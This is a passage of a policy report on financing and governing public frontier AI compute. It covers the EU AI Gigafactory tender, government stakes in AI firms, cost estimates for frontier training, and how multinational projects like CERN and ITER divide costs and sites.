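A company that wants to build a very large data centre has to convince investors that it will have customers. A government can help by becoming an anchor customer, which means promising, before construction starts, to buy a certain amount of computing time for several years. The company can then use that promise to raise money. The government gets computing time, while the company owns the building and the chips.

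The EU has chosen this model for its AI Gigafactories, the very large data centres that von der Leyen announced in February 2025. EuroHPC JU had no mandate to support them, so the member states had to change its founding regulation. The EU Council approved the change on 9 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*, and it became Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 in January. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical essay from the digital-policy think tank Open Future, explains that the regulation allowed governments to support the investments by contributing directly or by buying computing time in advance.

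EuroHPC JU took the second route on 30 July 2026, when it invited bids through its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Groups of companies, investors and public bodies can bid to build up to four medium-sized and three large Gigafactories, each in two phases. EuroHPC JU measures size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work, although it expects bidders to install newer chips.

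| | Medium project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

For comparison, JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful AI Factory, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

Seven complete projects would cost the EU up to €5 billion. National governments must at least match that, for an advertised total of up to €10 billion in public money. The European Commission hopes for at least €20 billion more from private investors. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, 18 member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly.

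Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion of the public money was committed, which is the EU's share of phase one. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states have yet to agree, and on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC JU. A bidder must therefore plan a data centre of 75,000 or 100,000 chips with a firm public order for only the first part.

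### What became of the 17% formula

In earlier descriptions of the scheme, the EU would pay 17% of a Gigafactory's capital cost, national governments 17% and private investors 66%. The tender caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment or the fixed sum for that phase, whichever is lower.

Suppose the consortium behind a large project spends €2 billion on equipment in phase one. Seventeen per cent would be €340 million, but the EU's limit is €200 million. With an equal national contribution, public money comes to €400 million, or 20% of the equipment cost. The full 34% is available only if the equipment costs less than about €1.2 billion. (A country may spend more than the EU does to get extra computing time, but the extra has to comply with the EU's rules on state aid.)

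Equipment is only part of the cost. The consortium also has to pay for the building, the site and all running costs, including staff and electricity. EuroHPC JU estimates that each Gigafactory will need a total investment of €4–5 billion or more.

The timing of payments matters as much as the percentages. A government that contributes capital usually pays during construction and may lose its money if the project fails. Under the tender, the public side starts paying only when the Gigafactory is ready and has passed a technical audit, which must happen within 18 months of signing. It then pays a pre-agreed price for five years. If construction costs more than planned, the consortium bears the loss.

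That protects taxpayers well, but they take on a different risk. Contracts signed in 2027 could run until 2033, and governments would still be paying the agreed price for chips installed in 2028, which will be old by then. For phase two, the tender limits this risk by not letting the price for a given amount of performance rise above the original offer. That could still be a poor price if market prices fall faster.

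### What governments would control

The computing time comes with software and support. For the large projects, 60% of the first purchase is for platforms where researchers and developers can build, train and adapt models. The other 40% is for finished AI services, which suit public offices and small firms without their own AI specialists. For the medium projects, the split is even. Later contracts can change these proportions.

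A government that helped finance a Gigafactory might want to use most of it at once to train a very large model. The consortium has to try to provide a single block of chips for such work, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement, so the government can't insist on it.

Governments would have more say over ownership and access. Each Gigafactory would answer to a Public Governance Body, which would have to approve any substantial change in the Gigafactory's ownership, finances or purpose. The body would also have to approve access for organisations from outside the EU if that access could raise security or strategic concerns. It would monitor what kinds of users the Gigafactory serves and could suggest stricter screening. To stop a training run, governments would have to rely on the EU's AI Act or some other law, because none of these powers allows it.

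The Gigafactories may also be too small for this to matter at the frontier. Belfield, whose proposal for an allied partnership comes later in this section, estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power. A large Gigafactory needs at least 100,000 chips and normally 150 megawatts for its computing equipment, about a thirtieth of that power. Belfield extrapolated from past trends, so his estimate could easily be far off. Consortia may also build more than the minimum, but they would get no extra EU money for it.

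### Why the deadline moved

Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October the deadline moved to 3 December because nobody had submitted one, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that interest was low, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for big contracts have little reason to submit early.

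On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium projects again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The deadline for large projects stayed at 3 December. The funding, technical requirements and other terms of the call did not change, but every bidder in either category had to resubmit through a new link, even if it had already sent in a complete bid.

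EuroHPC JU's earlier guidance on national commitments suggests that governments needed the extra time to pass their 2026 budgets. A country that had not yet adopted its budget could make a provisional commitment, but EuroHPC JU asked for a firm one six weeks before bidding closed. If the same rule applies to the tender, the November extension moved the deadline for firm commitments from 22 October to 24 December, by which time many parliaments have passed a budget.

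The deadline for the large projects later moved too, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare their proposals, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and to see construction begin that year.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, called the delay very regrettable but said that governments had asked for it. In Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, she said the Commission had expected four or five interested groups when it first tested the market, but received 77 proposals. But that round asked only for expressions of interest, which cost the companies very little.

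Some bidders have lost patience, including České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecommunications company that wants to build a Gigafactory near Prague. Its representative Jan Kavalírek complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that a strategic project needs predictable rules and that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional.

Others doubt the business model itself. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites a report in which three unnamed participants in the tender described growing scepticism about it. Industry experts quoted in the same report said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to splitting capacity equally between training models and using them, because they estimated that training accounts for about 30% of current demand and use for about 70%. This objection seems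 to be partly a misunderstanding, since the equal split applies only to the time that governments buy from the medium projects, and the consortium can sell the rest as it likes. The worry about demand is more serious, because public money would cover at most a third of the planned investment. Each consortium therefore needs other large customers, and the most likely ones are American.

### Who would benefit from the Gigafactories

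The simplest objection is that the scheme subsidises private operators. Governments that pay for an AI Factory own a supercomputer at the end, whereas those that support a Gigafactory own nothing after five years of helping a company finance its data centre. Open Future sums up the public role as "guaranteed demand".

The EU replies that it can't pay for facilities of this size alone, and that a limited public commitment will bring in much more private money. In ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, Virkkunen called access to computing power on this scale a "strategic necessity". Governments also receive computing time in return for their money. The objection is right if they pay too much or leave the machines idle, but if they use all the time and pay no more than they would elsewhere, they are ordinary customers with a long contract.

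It is harder to tell whether companies would have built the data centres anyway. České Radiokomunikace is already building the largest data centre in the Czech Republic and would extend it if its bid succeeded. Public money would probably make that project bigger, but it was not the reason the company started it.

The second objection concerns foreign companies. In March 2026, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI entrepreneurs, wrote to the Commission and EuroHPC JU's governing board because it was worried about hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the Forum asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which a hyperscaler from outside Europe held a dominant position, and to reserve computing capacity for European users. Otherwise, it argued,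 Europe would spend billions on making itself more dependent.

The tender published four months later partly meets the first demand. Each consortium needs a lead organisation under European control, and EuroHPC JU's definition of control covers vetoes and financial ties as well as majority ownership. Staff of the lead organisation or the operator must do the critical technical work within the EU. Companies from many other countries, including all members of the OECD, may still join a consortium.

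The Forum got much less of its second demand. A hyperscaler may rent part of a Gigafactory as an anchor customer, run that part itself and sell services from it. Those services may be exempt from the tender's general rules on European control, although user screening still applies. EuroHPC JU says large cloud companies can help a Gigafactory start quickly and cover its costs. That is probably true, particularly if demand is as weak as the industry experts say, but it means the EU is relying on the companies it wants to depend on less.

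The hardware raises the same difficulty. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to make sure the consortia can get what they need. Bidders must plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening, but are only encouraged to use European chips.

The Forum warned in March that several countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets and would struggle to commit money in time, and it asked for more flexible payment schedules. Eight months later, EuroHPC JU had to move the deadline for much the same reason.

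### Public shares in AI companies

In Spain's bid for a large Gigafactory, the Spanish government would be an investor as well as an anchor customer. According to El Derecho, the consortium consists of the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The Spanish government would have conflicting interests on price, because it would benefit as an investor from the higher prices it paid as a customer.

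In a joint venture, a government shares the profits and losses. Its control depends on how many shares it holds and what rights they carry. Small stakes are quite common. The Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 for $8.9 billion, and Britain launched a £500 million fund in April 2026 to invest in British AI companies.

In the United States, the debate has turned to public ownership of the frontier developers themselves. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* covers events up to June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and put the proceeds into a public wealth fund. Altman met him and said he supported the general idea, but not the 50% figure. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had not committed to any of the main points. President Trump spoke of making Americans "partners in this revolution" and planned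 to discuss it with company executives.

The three men all used the word "stake" but agreed on very little else, because a stake can be used to share profits or to share decisions. For sharing profits, a 10% stake is useful even if it carries no votes. Sanders's spokesman said that 50% would give the public decision-making power, and a stake of that size would at least let the government block most proposals that need a majority of shareholders.

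A government's financial interest in an AI company can conflict with its interest in safety. A government that receives dividends from OpenAI loses money when OpenAI stops training a model. If the dividends go into a fund for all citizens, voters lose money too. Public ownership could therefore make a government more reluctant to order a pause. A government that mainly cares about safety might do better with a "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over certain decisions and need not pay dividends. If the share paid none, the government could veto a dangerous training run without losing income.

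### Public laboratories and nationalisation

The US Department of Energy owns most of its national laboratories and pays contractors, often universities or companies, to run them. The government owns the supercomputers and normally pays the contractor's allowable costs, including many overruns. It also decides what each laboratory is for and can order work to stop. The contractor hires the staff, and can do so more freely than a government department could.

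The department's Genesis Mission builds on these laboratories. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI-assisted research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. An executive order can't provide new money, so the programme's size depends on Congress.

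Genesis and the Gigafactories assign almost opposite roles to government and companies. In Genesis, the American government provides its own laboratories, data and computers, and companies add models and technical help. In Europe's Gigafactories, companies will own the computers and governments will buy time on them. Genesis is under stronger public control, but its purpose is to speed up science, which makes it closer to a "CERN for AI for Good" than to a public developer of frontier AI.

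Full public ownership would go further, with the government employing the staff and owning the models. Hajdari notes that France nationalised its electricity industry after the Second World War and merged many private companies, including roughly 200 generators, into Électricité de France. The comparison with AI is limited because much of an AI company's value lies in its researchers, who could resign the day after a takeover, while power stations stay in place.

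Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the United States is very unlikely to nationalise the leading AI companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he argues that buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political resistance. The American government also has little recent experience of running such large projects itself.

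### An American-led partnership with allies

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership instead, in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. It would resemble the F-35 fighter jet programme, with one main contractor and subcontractors from the participating countries. The companies would contribute expertise and share in the profits. The US government would bring the partners together, obtain land, permits and energy quickly, and guard against foreign spies.

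The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers will already have claimed the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains one frontier model, with thorough risk assessments before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a new cluster and a new model every one or two years.
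4. The remaining private and national projects join.
5. The partnership negotiates with rival countries and lets them check some of what it is doing.

To give members access to the models, the partnership could either run a central service that users send requests to or transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Belfield compares the second method to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations under inspection.

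He ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It ranks first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race, and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks above it on security. The partnership ranks last on feasibility, and private projects rank first because they already exist. The rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate. A reader who cares most about getting something built soon could accept all of these rankings and still reject the proposal.

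In the fourth and most contentious phase of Belfield's plan, chip companies would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and possibly to nobody else for a time. Private frontier training would remain legal, but a developer that stayed outside the partnership could work only with older chips, so it would have little choice about joining. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four frontier projects to one. He also expects more bureaucracy and less variety in how people develop AI, and he wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

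It is also unclear why the companies would agree. Belfield expects governments and companies to share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but the largest American technology companies already invest on that scale without such a partnership. Public money may therefore not tempt them much, though faster permits, more electricity and protection from foreign intelligence services might.

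The allies would have less control than the United States, which would host and secure the clusters and make the final decisions after consulting the allies. Belfield thinks the allies would still have some influence because the project needs what they have, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips. They could in principle start a rival project, but he doubts that East Asian countries would risk their American military protection to do so. The US government could stop a training run that worried it, while an ally could only object or leave, and would probably lose access to the models if it left.

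## What a shared project costs and how countries divide the bill

Published cost figures for building AI at the frontier range from a few hundred million dollars to about €800 billion, largely because they cover different things.

### What the price covers

Analysts usually quote an amortised cost for a single training run, so a run that uses up a tenth of the chips' working life is charged a tenth of their purchase price, plus the electricity. A cluster is the whole machine, paid for up front and used for many runs, so adding its price to the cost of a run on it counts the same chips twice. A research programme costs the most over time because it also includes staff, experiments, failed runs and replacement chips.

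Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading run and the leading cluster, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The row for runs starts at about $480 million, the estimated cost of chips and electricity for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and is multiplied by 2.4 each year. The row for clusters starts at $3 billion, the cost of the hardware behind xAI's previous model, Grok 3, and is multiplied by 1.9 each year. Neither row includes staff, and the cluster row also excludes the building. Abecassis and colleagues repeat a warning from Epoch AI, the source of both starting figures, that the method "lacks reliability or has significant limitations".

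Cost projections depend heavily on the year from which growth is measured. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, the cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 but 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At the faster rate, the leading run of 2028 would cost about $21 billion instead of $6.6 billion. The Blueprint's growth rates for the cost of runs and clusters also can't both last. By 2033 one run would cost more than the leading cluster, which is impossible if the run uses up only part of that cluster's life.

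Estimates made in 2026 fit the slower rate fairly well so far. The Blueprint's figure for that year is $1.15 billion. *Sovereign by necessity* puts the 2026 generation of models in the hundreds of millions, based partly on a consultancy's claim, and projects $1–3 billion per model by late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, starts from about $1.5 billion in 2026 and reaches $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. The Blueprint's trend, extended to 2030, also gives $38 billion. Amodei's forecast of $5–10 billion runs by 2026, which the Blueprint mentions in a note, now looks too high. But *Sovereign by necessity* and the Blueprint both rely on Epoch AI's cost research, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

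A government that budgeted only for the final training run would run out of money long before it had a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on research computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final runs of models it released. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. The companies spent the rest on things like trial runs, synthetic training data and models they never released.

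These ratios come from only three companies, and the margins of error are wide. At those ratios, a developer with one final run of $1.15 billion would spend $5–12 billion on research computing. With the 2028 run of $6.6 billion, the total would be $29–69 billion. Staff costs are extra, and *Sovereign by necessity* puts research staff at a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model. A latecomer may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders' results. MiniMax's higher ratio is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not.

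### A European budget and a company's budget

The Centre for Future Generations' proposal has the most detailed budget for a public project. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, ask for €30–35 billion over three years and itemise €31.5 billion of it:

| Item | € billion |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips | 13.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
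| Connections between the chips | 5.0 |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1.0 |

(Their stated electricity assumptions come to only about €0.9 billion, but an error of that size hardly matters here.) They chose the number of chips so that Europe could compete with the leading companies by 2026.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The European plan averages €10.5 billion a year, so it seems to be competing with OpenAI on less than a quarter of what OpenAI would spend on compute.

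That comparison is too harsh on the European project, because OpenAI's $50 billion includes the computers used to answer customers' questions, which bring in revenue, while the European budget is mainly for developing models. OpenAI also rents most of its computers, so every year it pays for the owners' buildings, electricity and profits. Europe would buy its chips and still own them after three years, though they would be somewhat worn.

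The European plan's budget is closer to what OpenAI spends on research computing alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* projects that spending at about $9 billion for 2025. The European plan comes to €9 billion a year, excluding staff, which would have been about enough to keep pace with OpenAI's research that year. If OpenAI's spending on research computing has since grown as fast as its total spending, it is now about $27 billion a year.

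The comparison is similar for chips. One GB200 superchip does very roughly the work of five H100s, so 200,000 of them would equal about a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly four times as many as a year earlier, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. At that rate of growth, a budget for a fixed number of chips would be out of date before parliaments finished debating it.

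At the other extreme, Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for an EU frontier model, and suggests the idea is unrealistic. That is about 25 times the Centre's budget, and closer to the cost of a whole industry than of a model. Per year, it is more than a third of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026.

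### Would pooled computers be enough?

Abecassis and colleagues argue for pooling because training a model costs the same whether one country pays for it or ten do. Countries that share the training each save a lot, provided they have enough computers between them. Pooling saves little on the cost of using the model, which rises with the number of users in each country.

In October 2025, the Blueprint counted computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together. These figures are far below the real totals because they come from a database of known clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute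 Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million for China, twelve times the Blueprint's count, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk is confident only that the true number is within a factor of ten.

The shares have stayed more accurate than the counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, but governments there can't simply pool it, because five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a data centre in Frankfurt may well belong to Amazon. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that people can use a computer in another country through the cloud.

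Based on a database of announced projects, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have AI data centres with about 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The forecast for Europe in 2031 is almost 21 gigawatts, on the generous assumption that companies and governments build most of what they have announced.

A public project would have access to much less of this. The seven planned Gigafactories would open with the equivalent of at least 220,000 H100s in total. If a partnership could use all of those chips for 100 days, the computing would cost about $1.1 billion at $2 per chip per hour, a price within the range that Denain and Wu assume. That is roughly the cost of the leading training run of 2026. But construction is due to start only in 2027, governments will buy only part of the computing time, and by 2028 the leading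 run may cost six times as much.

Pooled European capacity could therefore probably train one respectable model, but it would not be enough for the experiments needed to develop the next one, which take several times as much computing as the final training run. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about reaching the frontier, but they also say keeping up with it will probably need significantly more investment.

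### Better methods instead of more chips

The Blueprint replies that results depend on how well a developer uses its resources as well as on how much it has. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier while spending less. DeepSeek is a good example. Its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 and, by Epoch AI's rough guess, took a tenth as much computation.

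Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether methods like DeepSeek's could generally make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A poorer laboratory could try to invent better methods faster than its rivals, and scarcity pushes researchers towards efficient ideas. But testing an idea at scale takes a lot of compute, and rich laboratories can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

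Copying is more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. However, the leaders can copy too, and they keep improving their own systems while a follower trains its version.

The biggest saving comes from distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. This is awkward for a project meant to provide independence, because distillation works only while a foreign company lets the project use its best models. Anthropic has already accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude.

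So better methods would narrow the gap, and a breakthrough might close it, but no government can base a budget on one. Juijn and colleagues also want Europe to try approaches that the American companies neglect, with 3–10 research programmes running in parallel. They expect this to take more compute than a single approach would, since any method that works will still need scaling up.

A project that only reproduced older models could save far more, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls so quickly. Progress at the frontier may also slow down. Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can keep quadrupling their compute for more than a few years, because the industry's annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion. A slowdown would make the frontier easier to catch, but a government can't count on that either.

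### Three ways to divide the bill

CERN's members pay in cash. The CERN Council sets each country's share in proportion to its average net national income over recent years, and it may cap the share of any one member. In principle, the organisation then spends the money where it gets the best value. If a machine costs more than planned, the extra comes out of the common budget.

The Large Hadron Collider ran over budget and behind schedule, though its record is good by the standards of such projects. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than planned, on a budget of 2.6 billion. CERN cut other work and borrowed, because its members didn't simply pay the difference. The planned completion date slipped from 2005 to 2007. The first beam circulated in September 2008, but an electrical fault damaged the magnets days later, and the machine didn't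 restart until November 2009.

The EU, as host, bears about 45% of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members bear about 9% each. They pay mostly in kind, by delivering finished components. The members agreed in advance how much credit each component would earn, so a member that makes a part for less keeps the difference, and one that overruns pays the excess. Paying in kind lets each government spend its contribution at home and learn to build fusion reactors. For that reason, several members make the same kind of part, and parts from different continents have to fit together.

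When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start up in 2016. By 2024, the estimate had reached about €20 billion. That year, the project's management presented a new schedule that moved the start of research to 2034 and added another €5 billion. Some of the delay came from parts of the reactor vessel that didn't fit closely enough to weld. Nobody had built a machine like ITER before, so the sharing rule explains only part of the delay and extra cost.

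All members of the European Space Agency (ESA) contribute cash to its science programme in proportion to national income, but each chooses how much to put into most other programmes, including rockets. ESA then tries to place contracts with each country's companies roughly in line with what that country paid. A finance minister who puts in 20% can tell parliament that about 20% of the work will go to domestic companies. The disadvantage is that ESA sometimes has to choose a supplier because of its nationality.

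Ariane 6, the rocket that ESA's members approved in 2014, was due to fly in 2020 but first flew in July 2024. The pandemic and ordinary technical problems contributed to the delay. ESA asked for another €230 million during development, and in 2023 its members agreed to subsidise the rocket's flights with up to €340 million a year.

In the F-35 programme, which Belfield uses as a model, partner countries fall into three tiers according to how much they pay. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its companies may bid for and how soon it gets its aircraft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that the programme is notorious for overruns and delays.

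An AI project would have trouble copying ESA's rule. In the Centre for Future Generations' budget for such a project, 41% of the money goes to Nvidia's superchips, so that share couldn't return to European members as contracts for their own industries. They would compete for the buildings, the electricity, the jobs and some of the networking. ITER's rule risks delay. A delay of several years is painful for a fusion reactor, but it would leave an AI project with a cluster that was obsolete when it opened. Cash in proportion to income is the fastest of the three but also the hardest to justify to voters at home, because a country may pay for years and have no building to show for it.

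### An example with five members

Suppose five countries with a combined economy of €10 trillion agree to fund a project with €10 billion a year, close to the amount the Centre for Future Generations proposes. They share the cost as CERN's members do, but use the size of each economy as a simple stand-in for national income.

| Member | Economy (€ trillion) | Share of the bill | Yearly payment (€ billion) |
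|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 40% | 4.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 15% | 1.5 |
| D | 1.2 | 12% | 1.2 |
| E | 0.8 | 8% | 0.8 |

Every member pays 0.1% of its economy. The rule looks fair and is easy to calculate, but it fixes only the shares. If the budget had to grow 1.9-fold a year to keep up with the leading clusters, the members would be paying almost 0.7% of their economies by the fourth year. The project also depends heavily on A. If A left, the others would have to raise their payments by two-thirds or cut the budget by 40%. The risk is real enough, since the US Congress struck out nearly all of the American payment to ITER for 2008. (Whether A should also have 40% of the votes is a separate question.)

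Now suppose C offers a new data centre in place of some of its cash. C values it at €1 billion, so it pays only €0.5 billion in cash that year. The project gets the data centre but has €9 billion to spend instead of €10 billion.

C's figure is what it spent on construction. The other members' engineers find that the cooling is too weak for the newest chips, and that the project could rent equally useful space elsewhere for the equivalent of €0.6 billion. C answers that a new building would take two years, a delay that matters a great deal in AI. Both positions are reasonable, because cost, market price and usefulness to the project are different measures of value.

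At the lower figure, C has contributed €1.1 billion instead of €1.5 billion, or about 0.07% of its economy, while everyone else pays 0.1%. If the other four countries cover the missing €0.4 billion in proportion to their shares, A pays an extra €188 million and E, the smallest, an extra €38 million. Part of this extra money pays for a building in C, which also brings C jobs and tax revenue.

The members can also disagree about when to credit the data centre's value. C owes €1.5 billion every year, but it provides the data centre only once, and the centre may last ten years. If the members spread its value over ten years, C gets a credit of only €100 million a year and still owes €1.4 billion in cash in the first year.

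The members could agree on the value before construction, as ITER's members did. C would then bear any overrun, which would give it good reason to control costs but also tempt it to build cheaply. If the members instead credited C with whatever it spent, it would have no reason to economise.

It might be simpler to separate C's contribution from the building. C would pay its full €1.5 billion in cash, and the project would rent a data centre through an open competition that C could enter. The rent would then serve as the valuation. C's finance minister might not like this, because C would have to raise all the cash first and might lose the competition.

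## How the work is divided when there is no single site

A country that pays for a shared project usually wants part of it within its borders, as C did in the example above. Some parts can go almost anywhere, but others lose much of their value if the members split them up. Which kind a part is depends mainly on how often the people working on it need to talk to each other and how often the chips need to exchange results.

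### Which work has to be in one place

| Function | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Close teams for large models; separate groups for exploratory studies | Small experiments can run anywhere |
| Large training runs | One team under one management, with technicians on site | Together, or joined by very fast links |
| Data preparation | Spread out, under common rules | Near the data |
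| Evaluation | Spread out, preferably independent of the developers | Anywhere with access to the model |
| Security testing | A few vetted specialists | Isolated, inside a guarded site |
| Service to users | Spread out | Spread out |

Research is the most disputed part of the division. Juijn and colleagues argue that AI experts are too scarce to spread across sites and that they learn more from each other when they work in one place. They cite a study that found that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, and they use Silicon Valley as an example of the benefits of clustering. But Silicon Valley benefits from people moving between its many employers, whereas a new public laboratory might be the only large AI employer in its area. Leading companies also develop AI across more than one office. Google DeepMind, for example, develops its Gemini models with large teams in London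 and California, although they answer to one management.

Abecassis and colleagues suggest many small exploratory studies alongside a few large projects. University groups can do the exploratory work at their own institutions, on modest computers. Members of the team that combines the results into one large model need to work much more closely with each other, because one person's change to the data can undo another's recent change to the network.

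The chips for a large training run work best close together, although developers can train across distant data centres. The engineers in charge can monitor the run from another country and restart it after a failure, as long as technicians on site replace the broken parts.

Data preparation is easier to share. Much of the work is now done by experts checking difficult answers, and a Finnish lawyer can check answers about Finnish law from Helsinki. Abecassis and colleagues propose that members pool the cost of this labelling, which leading companies each pay for alone. Sensitive data can stay in the country that owns it through federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and contributes to a shared model without handing the data over. Abecassis and colleagues mention work on this by GENCI, the French agency for research supercomputers, and the University of Bristol. Members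 still need common rules about what goes into the training data, because test scores will be too high if one centre trains the model on questions that another uses to test it.

Evaluation may improve when members spread it out. A test team in another country has less reason to please the developers, and native speakers notice mistakes that a central team would miss. But testing for dangerous abilities needs isolated machines and a small number of vetted people. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test of hacking skills.

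Serving users is the easiest function to distribute. Each copy of a finished model runs on a few servers and doesn't need to communicate with the other copies. A member can therefore host and pay for as many copies as its own population uses. However, every extra site that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

### Four layouts

| Layout | Where the staff work | Where the computers are | What members get at home |
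|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | One place | The same place | The host gets nearly everything |
| One talent hub with compute hubs (Juijn and colleagues) | One city | One to five campuses | One member gets the staff and a few get a data centre |
| A few core facilities (Abecassis and colleagues) | Several centres, fewer than the members | Mostly concentrated, with some work elsewhere | Some members get a research centre |
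| A network of national centres | Every member country | Every member country | Each member gets a centre |

A single campus is the simplest to manage and probably the best for research, but it gives the other members the least. The contest to host ITER shows how much hosting matters to governments. France and Japan both wanted the reactor, and the members argued for about 18 months before choosing Cadarache in southern France in June 2005. In return for giving way, Japan received a fifth of the research posts while paying about a tenth of the cost, as well as European support for a Japanese director-general and for research facilities in Japan. An AI project could hardly spend 18 months choosing a site. A suitable site might also be hard to find, since the 200,000 superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, with related equipment, would need about 470 megawatts, more than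 many local grids can supply at short notice.

Juijn and colleagues therefore propose putting the researchers and the chips in different places. The talent hub would be in a large city with good transport, an existing AI community and a good quality of life for researchers from abroad. The compute hubs would go where there is space, a fast internet connection and steady clean power, such as hydroelectric or nuclear. They compare this to the United States, where much of the talent is in California and many of the data centres are in Arizona. With five compute hubs, each would have 40,000 superchips and need about 94 megawatts of power. Juijn and colleagues advise against putting chips in every member country, because training would become too inefficient. They also warn against a separate training run for each language, which would produce several inferior models.

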